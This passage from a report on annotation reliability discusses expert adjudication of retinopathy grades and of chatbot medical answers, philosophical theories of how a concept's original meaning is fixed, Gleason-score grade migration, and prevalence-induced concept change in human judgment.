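The figures also do not show whether the panels used the original standard. If retina specialists in general had shifted to a different standard, the five panels would have agreed just as closely.

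A comparison from a reading center in Wisconsin suggests that much of this repeatability comes from training and a shared scale rather than from discussion. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, had certified readers with over ten years' experience grade 129 eyes on a 12-step scale that clinical trials use. They tested three procedures:

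- A single reader graded each eye.
- Two readers graded it independently, and a senior reader decided if they differed.
- Three or more readers graded it, and the majority grade became the label.

The team then repeated each procedure in full. Weighted kappa between the two runs was above 0.8 for all three procedures, including the single reader, and highest for majority rule. But majority rule left 11% of the eyes (about 14) without a grade, compared with 1.5% (about 2) for the other two procedures. If the ungraded eyes were the hardest to grade, leaving them out may partly explain why majority rule had the highest agreement.

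Domalpally and colleagues conclude that two readers with an adjudicator should be the "gold standard" because this procedure gives high agreement and loses few eyes from the dataset. These are good practical reasons, but neither concerns accuracy. The comparison had no independent record of how diseased each eye was, so it can't show that an adjudicator's grade is right more often than a single reader's.

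### Two experts and 114 passages

Adjudicators of chatbots' medical answers were much less consistent in *Beyond Majority Vote*. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, passage by passage, for factual errors. They found only six errors among the 1,339 passages on which every annotator agreed. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5, to look for errors the annotators had missed.

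The adjudicators reviewed 834 passages. On almost all of them, the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. A medical expert judged each passage, and so did a fact-checker who searched for published evidence. The adjudicators worked alone, so this did not test discussion. For some passages, the researchers obtained a second verdict of the same type.

Two medical experts judged 114 of the passages and gave the same verdict on 92, or 81%. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, barely above chance, because 202 of their 228 verdicts, or 89%, were "error" and only 26 were "no error". If we shuffled those verdicts and paired them at random, about 80% of the pairs would match. The table compares the actual results with the average from such a shuffle, both for these passages and for the 203 that two fact-checkers judged.

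| Verdicts on a passage | Medical experts | Expected by chance | Fact-checkers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "error" | 90 | 89.4 | 118 | 112.2 |
| Both "no error" | 2 | 1.4 | 19 | 13.2 |
| One of each | 22 | 23.1 | 66 | 77.6 |

The medical experts had 22 disagreements, against 23.1 expected by chance, which gives an alpha of 1 − 22/23.1, or about 0.05. The fact-checkers agreed less often, on 67% of passages, but their alpha was higher, at about 0.15, because their verdicts were more varied, so chance would have produced less agreement. A medical expert and a fact-checker agreed about 73% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.18.

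The low alpha matters to any project that relies on one expert. At least one medical expert answered "no error" on 24 of the 114 passages, and on 22 of those the other expert answered "error". A project that consulted only one expert would have recorded a label for each of these 22 passages with no sign of the disagreement.

However, a low alpha doesn't prove that the experts were bad judges. Suppose every passage contained an error and each expert independently missed one error in nine. The results would look much like those in the table, and every verdict of "error" would be correct. The results would look the same if the experts had ignored the passages and answered "error" 89% of the time. Alpha can't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers had chosen passages that already showed signs of an error. A random sample would have included more correct passages and shown whether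 the experts could tell these from passages with errors. With only 114 passages, the 95% confidence interval for alpha is also wide, from −0.12 to 0.27.

The experts' written comments make it unlikely that they were ignoring the passages. One chatbot answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. An expert at first found no error, then read GPT-5's objection that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically doesn't cause them. The expert agreed, explaining that the body absorbs fat elsewhere. This is a good example of a correction because the objection pointed to a fact the expert could check against their own knowledge.

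The medical experts initially found errors in 65% of cases, and in 85% after reading comments from annotators and GPT-5. But the researchers had instructed experts who found no error, or felt unable to judge, to assume the comments were correct and judge the passage again, so a verdict of "error" at that stage doesn't show that the expert independently agreed with the comment. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing but mistaken comment could have had too much influence.

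In another case, a chatbot answer described long-term fatigue and dizziness as a known complication of Rocky Mountain spotted fever. A fact-checker couldn't find this on the websites of major clinics and concluded that the chatbot had made it up. A medical expert considered it a possible complication. A third adjudicator could break the tie, but evidence from patients who had recovered from the disease would better show who was right.

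GPT-5's measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of labels. When the researchers used only the passages on which all the first annotators agreed, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. When they added the medical experts' verdicts, 90% did. Some of this increase may have occurred because GPT-5's own comments influenced the experts. But when the researchers ran GPT-5 again and scored its new answers against the same labels, the figure was still about 82%.

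The adjudicators also had a broader definition of an error than the first annotators. The original guidelines excluded checking references from the task, but the medical experts' instructions listed references to nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. If an annotator passed a paragraph without checking its references, and an expert later rejected it because one was invented, both followed their instructions. The paragraph was always wrong in the ordinary sense, but the new label reflects a change in the standard rather than a mistake by the annotator.

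The same issue arose when the researchers applied their method to MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts found errors in 51 of 65 passages that GPT-5 had flagged and the dataset's own annotators had passed. One of these errors, a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, seemed unlikely to harm anyone, but the original project had focused on errors that could cause harm. The researchers therefore caution against treating their result as an audit of MedExpert under its own definition of the task.

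## What the original concept could be

This report has so far used the city's written instructions as a stand-in for the original concept, but the engineers and their first annotators may have meant something else by "pedestrian". They may have meant the kind of thing that their first examples belonged to. The concept could also consist in the first annotators' dispositions to apply the word, or in the purpose that the labels served. A man walking across the road is a pedestrian on all four accounts, but the accounts differ on the scooter rider and the cyclist.

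| What fixes the concept | Scooter rider | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| The written definition | open | no |
| The kind that the first examples belonged to | depends on the kind | depends on the kind |
| The first annotators' dispositions | depends on how they first came across one | no |
| The purpose, if it was to measure foot traffic | no | no |
| The purpose, if it was to protect people from cars | yes | yes |

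The new label is yes in both cases. For the cyclist, this reflects a changed standard if the concept is fixed by the definition or the annotators' dispositions, but a correction if it is fixed by the aim of protecting people. For the scooter rider, it could be a refinement, a correction or a new mistake.

### Definitions and purposes

Anyone can look up a written definition years later, but its writers may have stated their own concept badly. For instance, the city's wording excludes a woman in a wheelchair, which the engineers probably didn't intend. This problem is common. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1970) says we can define "bachelor" outright as "man who has never been married", but he thinks the overwhelming majority of general names can't be defined this way.

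Appealing to the purpose works well for the wheelchair user. She takes up space on the sidewalk and a car could injure her, so she should be included whether the city wanted to measure foot traffic or to protect people.

But a purpose alone makes the concept too broad. If the city wants cars to brake in time, it has a reason to detect deer too, but a detector that labeled a deer "pedestrian" would still be making a mistake, even a useful one. The aim of protecting people also doesn't show that excluding cyclists was an error, because the engineers may have planned to protect cyclists with a separate detector and keep the two concepts distinct.

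### Reference fixed by samples

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam argued that the samples people point to can fix what a word refers to, even when nobody can define it. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. People there call this liquid "water", and at normal temperatures it looks and tastes like ours.

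In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam concludes that the two men were still talking about different liquids, so what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what their words refer to.

Putnam argues that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of research. Someone from Earth who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken, and a later chemist who refused to call it water would not have changed the word's meaning.

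The samples can include errors. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker doesn't want anyone to learn the word from it, because they pointed to it assuming it held the same liquid as most of what people call water. Likewise, if an annotator mistook a few mannequins for people in the city's training examples, mannequins still aren't pedestrians.

Saul Kripke made a related argument about names. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Henry Jackman, 1999) gives the example of the ancient philosopher Thales. Even if we know very little about Thales, we can refer to him because our use of his name belongs to a chain of uses that began with him.

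### Deference to experts

Putnam added that speakers share the work of using a word, which he called the division of linguistic labor. He compared a community to a factory in which some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and others test whether the metal is gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most don't need to know how to test for gold, because they can rely on people who do. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he still referred to elms when he said "elm".

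Together, the samples and the deference explain how later experts can correct earlier users. Suppose a jeweler in 1700 sold a ring as gold, and a laboratory now finds that it is gilded brass. By "gold", the jeweler meant the same metal as the accepted samples, and would have had good reason to trust a better test. The label was therefore false in 1700, even if nobody at the time could have shown it. Retina specialists who find a missed microaneurysm are in a similar position to the laboratory.

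This works less well for the city. Putnam's example of a word that involves no division of labor is "chair", and "pedestrian" seems much closer to "chair" than to "gold". The first examples of pedestrians were all human beings, but that kind also includes van drivers. They also all moved by their own muscle power, but that kind includes cyclists and excludes a man on an electric scooter. Or the relevant kind might be people whom a car could easily injure, which includes both. No scientists have the job of finding out what makes two road users the same, whereas chemists can investigate this for liquids.

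"Toxic" and "sarcastic" raise a similar problem. In his 1970 paper, Putnam describes natural kinds as classes whose usual features come from some deep-lying mechanism. Gold's color and weight both depend on its atoms, so an expert who examines the atoms can overrule someone who goes by color. An expert can also overrule a layperson about whether a chemical is toxic, because its effects depend on what it does inside the body.

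Toxic comments include threats, slurs and insults, which may have nothing in common except that people find them unacceptable. An expert can still correct individual labels, for example by pointing out that an innocent-looking phrase is a slur in a community the annotator doesn't know. But it is hard to imagine a discovery about comments in general that would show that friendly swearing was toxic all along.

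With sarcasm, each item does involve a hidden fact, which is what the writer intended. If a reviewer who praised a product says she meant every word, "sarcastic" was presumably the wrong label. Her testimony settles what she was doing, but not where sarcasm ends and playful exaggeration begins.

### Which later changes deserve deference

Even where people defer to later usage, they defer to the reasons for it. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) separates changes that people make for a reason from mere drift. People stopped calling whales "fish" because they discovered that whales have more in common with mammals. By contrast, "zipper" went from a brand name to a general term because people gradually forgot that the fasteners had ever had another name. Similarly, "meat" once meant food in general, so someone who called bread "meat" centuries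 ago wasn't wrong.

Jackman imagines learning that in three years scientists will no longer classify a substance as a protein. He would take this as evidence that the substance isn't a protein now, since the scientists probably discovered something. He would not defer in the same way to a forecast that "Prozac" will become the general word for a type of drug.

By this test, the engineers would have little reason to defer to a panel that now counts cyclists as pedestrians. The engineers already knew that cyclists ride bicycles and that cars can injure them, so if the panel has a reason for including cyclists, it is probably an argument about what the detector should do rather than a new fact about them.

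### Finite use fits many rules

If no hidden nature fixes the concept, it might be fixed by what the first annotators meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the everyday idea that we meant something specific by our words in the past, and that this determines how to use them correctly now. Kripke challenged this idea in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein.

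Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic replies that, given what you meant by "plus" in the past, the answer should be 5. As Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the problem, the skeptic suggests that you meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

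Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The suggestion that you meant quus by "plus" is absurd, but the skeptic asks which fact about you makes it false.

Labels have the same problem in a less absurd form. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe each figure in the city's images, such as whether the person is standing and whether there is a motor. That makes 32 possible combinations. If the annotators labeled examples of 20 of them, each of the other 12 could be a yes or a no, so $2^{12}$, or 4,096, rules fit all their labels. Some of these rules include scooter riders and others don't. All of them exclude ordinary cyclists if the annotators labeled such cyclists "no", but some would include a cyclist whose combination of features they never labeled.

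A natural reply is that you would have answered 125 if someone had asked you earlier, and this disposition shows that you meant plus. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition.

The problem of mistakes matters most for labeling. Annotators who glance at the image of the van are disposed to answer "no", because they overlook the woman. If their dispositions defined "pedestrian", that answer would be correct. We could count only their dispositions under conditions in which they make no mistakes, but we can't specify those conditions without already knowing which answers are mistakes. Definitions of an idealized labeler may be circular in the same way.

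### How use can fix a meaning and still contain mistakes

Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. On this account, a word's meaning is the one that makes as many of its users' commitments true as possible. No single habit defines the meaning, so any habit, however stable, can be a mistake if it conflicts with enough of the others.

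For example, suppose the first annotators labeled 1,000 images and overlooked ten half-hidden people. 990 of their labels would be right if "pedestrian" meant "person on foot", and all 1,000 would be right if it meant "person on foot who isn't half hidden". But the annotators also believe that someone walking behind a van is still a pedestrian, and they would withdraw their "no" if they saw the next frame. Neither would make sense under the narrower meaning, so "person on foot" is the better interpretation and the ten labels were mistakes.

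This reply explains how errors are possible, but someone must still judge how much a general belief should weigh against a large number of labels. A skeptic could also reinterpret the words the annotators use to state their beliefs, including "walker" and "behind".

Kripke's solution, on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking for a fact about the individual. On this view, we say that someone means plus when their answers agree closely enough with those of their community. This gives us grounds to correct an annotator who disagrees with everyone else, but it helps much less when all the annotators have changed how they apply a concept in the same way.

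The principle of charity also gives no single answer when two interpretations do equally well, as they may with the scooter rider.

### The islanders and the airplane

The philosopher Mark Wilson described such a case in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), and Jackman's 1999 paper adapts it. On an isolated island, everything that flies is a bird. The islanders, whom Wilson called Druids, have a word, "ave", for the creatures they see overhead. They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and they have never had to choose between "bird" and "flying thing" as the meaning of the word.

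Then an airplane arrives, and an islander called Edwin sees it. If he first sees it in the air, he calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he doesn't call it an ave, and when it later takes off he concludes that aves aren't the only things that fly. In the version retold in *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, the airplane has crashed before Edwin finds it, and he takes it for a house.

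In both cases Edwin thinks he is using "ave" as he always has. He believes he has learned something about aves and that one of his old beliefs was false. He would give opposite labels to the same airplane, depending only on where he first saw it.

Real words have developed in this way. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold, such as dissolving in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. Chemists learned to tell the two metals apart in the eighteenth century, when very little of the supposed gold was platinum, and they decided that people had been mistaking platinum for gold. Large platinum deposits were discovered in South Africa only in the 1920s. As Jackman points out in his discussion of charity, if that platinum had entered circulation before chemists could distinguish it from gold, people might now recognize two types of gold, just as they count two different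 minerals, nephrite and jadeite, as jade. So the verdict that platinum was never gold may have depended partly on the order of events, even though it looks like a model case of experts correcting a mistake.

### What Edwin meant before the airplane came

Philosophers disagree about how to describe Edwin's earlier use of "ave". According to Jackman, Wilson suggested that the word at first referred partly to birds and partly to flying things. On this view, a sentence was true if it was true on both readings, and neither true nor false if it was true on only one. "Some aves are tasty" was true, but "all aves lay eggs" had no truth value, because it holds for birds but not for every possible flying thing. When Edwin settled on one reading, the word's meaning changed without his noticing.

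Jackman's own view, temporal externalism, is that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. On this view, if Edwin ends up using "ave" for flying things, that is what he meant all along, although nothing had settled it at the time. So a relabel that counts as a refinement on Wilson's account can count as a correction on Jackman's.

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would need an underlying belief about aves that already allowed for later events. A speaker in 1750 could believe that water is whatever fills the lakes, and that liquid was already there. Edwin had no comparable way to allow for an airplane that might or might not land.

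Jackman counts only later uses that belong to what he calls an accessible equilibrium. This is a consistent way of using the word that preserves enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and past applications, and no alternative is significantly better. When usage no longer fits any such equilibrium, the meaning has changed. For example, "girl" once applied to boys as well, and people who used it that way weren't making a mistake.

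Suppose the city's first annotators labeled 500 cyclists "no" and never labeled a scooter rider. Counting cyclists as pedestrians would overturn 500 labels and a written rule, while excluding them would overturn nothing. Including cyclists is therefore not accessible, and a panel that includes them has changed the concept, even on a theory that gives later use unusual authority. Either answer about scooter riders is accessible.

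Jackman accepts that if a community splits and the two groups develop the same word in incompatible ways, neither is entitled to say what their common predecessors meant. Waymo and the emergency-braking project treat scooter riders in incompatible ways. If both inherited the word "pedestrian" from the same earlier practice, there is no answer to whether scooter riders were pedestrians under that practice.

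### What reflective endorsement can show

Reflective endorsement is a person's acceptance of a label after considering the case, the reasons and their other judgments. It helps catch carelessness and seems to be better evidence than a quick vote. But if Edwin had first seen the airplane somewhere else and given it the opposite label, he would have endorsed that label just as sincerely.

The city's annotators could easily be in his position. Suppose one group first sees a scooter rider waiting among walkers at a crossing. They call him a pedestrian, and when they learn that his scooter has a motor, they conclude that some pedestrians have motors. Another group first sees him overtaking bicycles in the road. They decide he is not a pedestrian, and when they later see him at the crossing, they conclude that not everyone who stands there is a pedestrian. On reflection, each group would say that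 it had followed the original concept.

A panel's endorsement of a label is some evidence that the label is compatible with the original concept. It doesn't show that the concept required the label, because the panel could have endorsed the opposite label too. So even if the panel sincerely reports that "this is what we always meant", we can't tell from the report whether the label is a correction or a refinement.

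A sense of continuity is not a reliable sign that the standard has stayed the same, either. Edwin's was at least consistent with how he had used the word before. Annotators who have forgotten that the city excludes cyclists could feel the same continuity while contradicting hundreds of their own earlier labels.

### When a revised concept is still about the same subject

If the city knowingly adopts a broader concept of a pedestrian, it may still want to claim that it is detecting the same thing as before, only better. Philosophers have argued about such claims since 1950, when Rudolf Carnap proposed that philosophy should replace inexact concepts with more exact ones, a procedure he called explication. P. F. Strawson replied in 1963 that someone who answers a question with a new concept may have changed the subject.

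*Construction and continuity* (Jackman, 2020) describes how later writers have responded. Sally Haslanger distinguishes three projects: examining a concept as people understand it, investigating which kind of thing they actually apply the word to, and working out what purpose the concept serves and which concept would serve it best. These correspond roughly to the written definition, the samples and the purpose.

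Haslanger argues that improving a concept needn't change the subject. People tend to assume that "parent" means an immediate progenitor, but their use of the word may show that they have been tracking a social role, such as primary caregiver. A philosopher who points this out is revealing a meaning the word already had, rather than proposing a new one. Herman Cappelen objects, in essence, that the project then describes the existing concept and improves only our understanding of it.

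Under her argument, relabeling the cyclist could count as a correction if the city had been tracking people at risk from cars all along. But the argument depends on what people apply the word to, and the city's annotators consistently refused to apply "pedestrian" to cyclists. The argument is stronger for the wheelchair user if the annotators had been labeling wheelchair users "yes" despite the definition's wording.

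Cappelen proposes instead that topics are coarser than extensions (an extension is the set of things a word applies to), so a word's extension can change while people go on discussing the same topic. This seems right about Pluto, since astronomers before and after the vote in Prague were all talking about planets. On this view, the city could include cyclists and still truthfully say that its detector is about pedestrians. But the city couldn't infer that the old label was wrong, because the cyclist was outside the old extension.

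Sarah Sawyer thinks Cappelen's account leaves too little room for a whole community to be wrong. She separates a word's meaning, which can change, from the concept behind it, which depends on people's relations to objective properties. A revision is then an improvement if it brings the meaning closer to the concept. On this view, the engineers, and everyone else at the time, could have been mistaken about cyclists. But someone would still have to say which property "pedestrian" had been tracking. A car could easily injure either a walker or a cyclist, but only the cyclist has wheels, and we can't work out from Sawyer's distinction which of these facts matters.

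## Whether judges keep to the same standard over time

Suppose the city knew exactly what its engineers meant by "pedestrian" and still employed the annotators they had trained. Those annotators' judgments of the disputed images would be a good test only if they still applied the word as they had at the start. The most direct way to check is to have people judge the same items twice, years apart, without seeing their earlier answers. Pathologists have done this with slides of prostate tissue.

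### Rereading old slides

Pathologists use the Gleason score to grade prostate cancer. They grade the two most common growth patterns in the tissue, each from 1 (close to normal) to 5 (most abnormal), and add the grades. For example, cancer that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. A higher score means the cancer is more likely to spread.

In the mid-1980s, doctors routinely gave newly diagnosed prostate tumors scores of 2 to 5. By 2005 such low scores were rare, although the scoring system had not changed in the previous decade, according to UConn Health Center's *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005). Several reports had also found that patients with a given score were living longer. Peter Albertsen, a urologist at the center, and his colleagues wanted to know whether patients were really doing better or pathologists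 were scoring differently.

Researchers collected the original slides of 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. Between 2002 and 2004, an experienced pathologist rescored the slides without knowing the first scores. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. The new score was higher for 55% of the samples, lower for 14% and the same for 31%.

Ordinary inconsistency would lower about as many scores as it raised. If it raised 14% of the scores and lowered 14%, a general upward shift would account for the other 41% that rose. This split is rough, because a general shift would also cancel some of the decreases caused by inconsistency. It also doesn't show which of the higher scores came from the shift.

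A single strict reader could produce a similar result. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviews a French study in which ten pathologists scored the same 104 cases. The share each placed in the 4 to 6 band ranged from 18.5% to 68.4%. But two other pathologists rescored samples of Albertsen's slides and also gave higher scores than the originals, so one person's strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

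### Lower death rates without fewer deaths

The new scores couldn't affect what had already happened to these men. Yet mortality appeared 28% lower when the researchers used the new scores and adjusted for the mix of scores.

Suppose 200 men have a score of 6 and another 200 have a score of 7. Ten years later, 20 men in the first group and 60 in the second have died. A pathologist then rereads the slides and raises the 100 most dangerous-looking 6s to 7. Fifteen of those 100 men are among the dead.

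| | Deaths by old score | Deaths by new score |
|---|---|---|
| Score 6 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Score 7 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| All men | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The death rate is now lower at both scores, though the same 80 men died. The men who moved had a death rate of 15%, which is high for a 6 but low for a 7, so moving them lowered both rates. Adjusting for the mix of scores makes the change in scoring look like medical progress. If each score gets half the weight, as in the original group, the new rates average 15%, a quarter below the true 20%.

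Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the one they moved to. Albertsen warned that it may produce "a false sense of therapeutic accomplishment".

The BJU International paper *Are historical studies relevant in the setting of grade migration?* describes a comparison that grade migration probably distorted. Swedish men diagnosed in 2005 and 2006 were less likely to die than men with similar grades in a trial from the 1990s. But mortality was similar when researchers compared the trial's patients with later patients one grade higher. A labeling project could make the same mistake with any figure it breaks down by label, such as the injury rate among people labeled as pedestrians.

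### Two pathologists and their own cases

Albertsen's pathologist applied the standards of the early 2000s, so the study measures how far the profession's practice had moved, but not whether individual pathologists had changed. A smaller 2002 study by Smith and colleagues comes closer to testing whether individuals changed. In 2000, two specialists rescored specimens they had diagnosed between 1989 and 1991, without seeing their original diagnoses. The researchers counted a change only if the score moved between three bands: 6 or lower, 7, and 8 or higher.

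Of 23 biopsies, 8 moved up and 2 moved down. Of 15 specimens from surgery, 2 moved up and none moved down. Differences in strictness between readers can't explain the upward shift, because the readers were the same. However, there were only 12 changes, and if moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time.

The two specialists also had about ten more years of experience by the rereading. If they had learned to spot patterns they used to miss, some of the higher scores were corrections. The rereading can't show whether the scores rose because the specialists had become more skilled or because they had lowered their threshold.

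Semsarian and colleagues found two more studies of this kind. Chism and colleagues compared biopsies from 1987 to 1993 with one pathologist's readings in 1998, and Swanson published a comparison of surgical specimens in 2020.

| Study | First diagnosis | Rereading | Specimens | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 1989–1991 | 2000 | 23 biopsies | 35% | 9% |
| Smith | 1989–1991 | 2000 | 15 from surgery | 13% | 0% |
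| Chism | 1987–1993 | 1998 | 23 biopsies first scored 6 | 74% | 9% |
| Albertsen | 1990–1992 | 2002–2004 | 454 biopsies first scored 6 | 38% | 5% |
| Swanson | 1985–1995 | date not reported | 499 from surgery | 66% | 3% |

The review rates the studies by Chism and Swanson at high risk of bias, and each relied on one new reader. Still, all four studies found many more moves up than down.

### Announced and unannounced changes

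Semsarian and colleagues think that both explicit and implicit changes caused the shift. The explicit changes are on record, so anyone comparing old scores with new ones can allow for them. In 2005 an international conference of pathologists moved some growth patterns from grade 3 to grade 4, and another in 2014 widened grade 4 further. The profession also abolished grades 1 and 2.

Implicit changes are shifts in the thresholds pathologists use in practice. The studies by Smith, Chism and Albertsen are better evidence of these shifts because their rereadings all took place before the 2005 conference. Swanson's larger figure may combine both kinds of change.

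A biopsy needle removes only a little tissue, and a tumor with a low biopsy score often got a higher score once surgeons had removed it and a pathologist could examine all of it. Albertsen suggested that this may have made pathologists reluctant to give biopsies low scores, which would explain the implicit shift.

This would be sensible, but it could also change what the score describes. According to an editorial in BJU International, a biopsy can be graded correctly and still miss the worst part of the tumor. If a pathologist in 1990 gave a 5 to a sample with only mild patterns, the 5 could be right for the sample but too low for the tumor. A pathologist who now gives the same sample a 6, with the rest of the tumor in mind, is no longer scoring only the sample.

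Rereading old slides has an advantage over comparing scores from different years, because the tissue is the same. In Sweden, the share of low-risk tumors with a score of 7 or more rose from 16% in 1998 to 40% in 2011. Doctors were finding cancers earlier, which should have lowered the scores, so the rise suggests a change in grading. But the scores came from different tumors, and doctors had begun to take more samples from each prostate, which gives a pathologist more chances to find a dangerous pattern. In one comparison, the median number of samples rose from 6 before 2005 to 10 afterward.

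None of these studies shows that the newer scores are worse. The pathologist Jonathan Epstein argues that the revised system reflects the disease more accurately.

### When blue dots become rare

Psychologists have shifted people's standards within a single session. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue".

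Some students saw a steady mix, with half the dots coming from the blue half of the range. For the others, the share from the blue half was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there from dot 351 onward. By the last 200 dots, the students who saw this decline had become more likely to call the in-between colors blue. The answers of students who saw the steady mix hardly changed, so making hundreds of judgments didn't by itself change their standard.

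The researchers repeated the experiment with several variations.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Basic version with dots | widened |
| 2 | 39 | Students knew that blue dots would become rarer | widened |
| 3 | 91 | Some had instructions to stay consistent, and some of these could also win a bonus | widened |
| 4 | 37 | For some, the share of blue dots fell abruptly | widened |
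| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common, from 6% to 50% | narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Students judged whether faces were threatening | widened |
| 7 | 84 | Students judged whether research proposals were ethical | widened |

In the third study, the researchers offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. By their statistical measure, students who received this offer shifted about 30% less than those who received no special instructions. Students who received only the instruction shifted slightly more than those who received none. The bonus was small and most students were unlikely to win it, so a stronger incentive might have had a larger effect.

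The face study used 60 computer-generated faces, ranging from least to most threatening, and the share of threatening faces again fell from 50% to 6%. As threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the in-between faces to be threats.

In the last study, students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. The effect therefore occurs in ethical judgments as well as in judgments of colors shown for half a second.

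All the participants were Harvard students, and the concepts had no official boundary. Levari and colleagues acknowledge that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so their results show that the standard moved, but not that the later answers were worse. Widening a category can be reasonable, as when a shopper who can't find yellow bananas accepts speckled ones as ripe. It is a problem when the standard is supposed to stay fixed. For example, a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

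The students who tried to stay consistent presumably thought they were succeeding, much as Edwin thought he was using "ave" as he always had.

### How a comparison can move the boundary

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025) discuss in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. According to this theory, people judge an item by comparing it with others they have seen. Its apparent blueness $J$ depends on its position between the most purple and the bluest dot ($R$), and on the share of recent dots that were less blue ($F$):

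$$J=wR+(1-w)F$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and a student answers "blue" whenever $J$ exceeds 0.5. A dot 40% of the way from purple to blue has an $R$ of 0.4. While the colors are evenly spread, 40% of the dots are less blue than this one, so $F$ and $J$ are also 0.4 and the student answers "not blue".

When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, 94% come from the purple half, and four fifths of those are less blue than this one. $F$ is then 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75, and $J$ is about 0.58. The student now answers "blue", even though the dot and the cutoff are the same as before.

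Later work by Levari supports this account. Adding more extreme examples of the rare category, which lowers $R$ for the in-between items, reduced or removed the effect.

The theory suggests that a panel's verdict could depend on which other images it reviews. The man on the scooter may look like a borderline pedestrian among street scenes full of walkers, but he may seem one of the more pedestrian-like figures in a batch with hardly any walkers.

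### Feedback can reverse the shift

Earlier research had mostly found that people become stricter when targets are rare. For example, people who search X-rays of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when few bags contain one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether the students judging blue dots departed from this pattern because they had received no feedback.

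The analysis covered 51 of the 60 people recruited online. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without feedback. In both rounds, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't.

A second experiment, with 48 people, used shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy. Again, people became stricter with feedback. In the round without feedback, they widened the category if they did that round first, but kept their stricter threshold if they had just finished the round with feedback.

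Lyu and colleagues think people try to correct errors they believe they are making. Without feedback, people notice that they keep answering "no" and may suspect they have become too strict. With feedback, they see that most of their errors are false alarms. Suppose someone misjudges 10% of blue dots and 10% of other dots. If half of 100 dots are blue, they make five misses and five false alarms. If only 10 are blue, they make one miss and nine false alarms, so answering "blue" less often seems wise.

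People moved their boundary when the mix changed, even though the researchers scored every answer against the same midpoint, so feedback was not enough to keep their standard constant. A panel judging disputed labels usually gets no feedback, because nobody has the correct answers.

### Weaker results in later studies

The finding that people narrow their categories with feedback has held up better than the finding that they widen them without it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, showed people images of white blood cells, including abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both medical professionals and novices who got feedback became stricter about calling a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, both groups shifted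 little or not at all.

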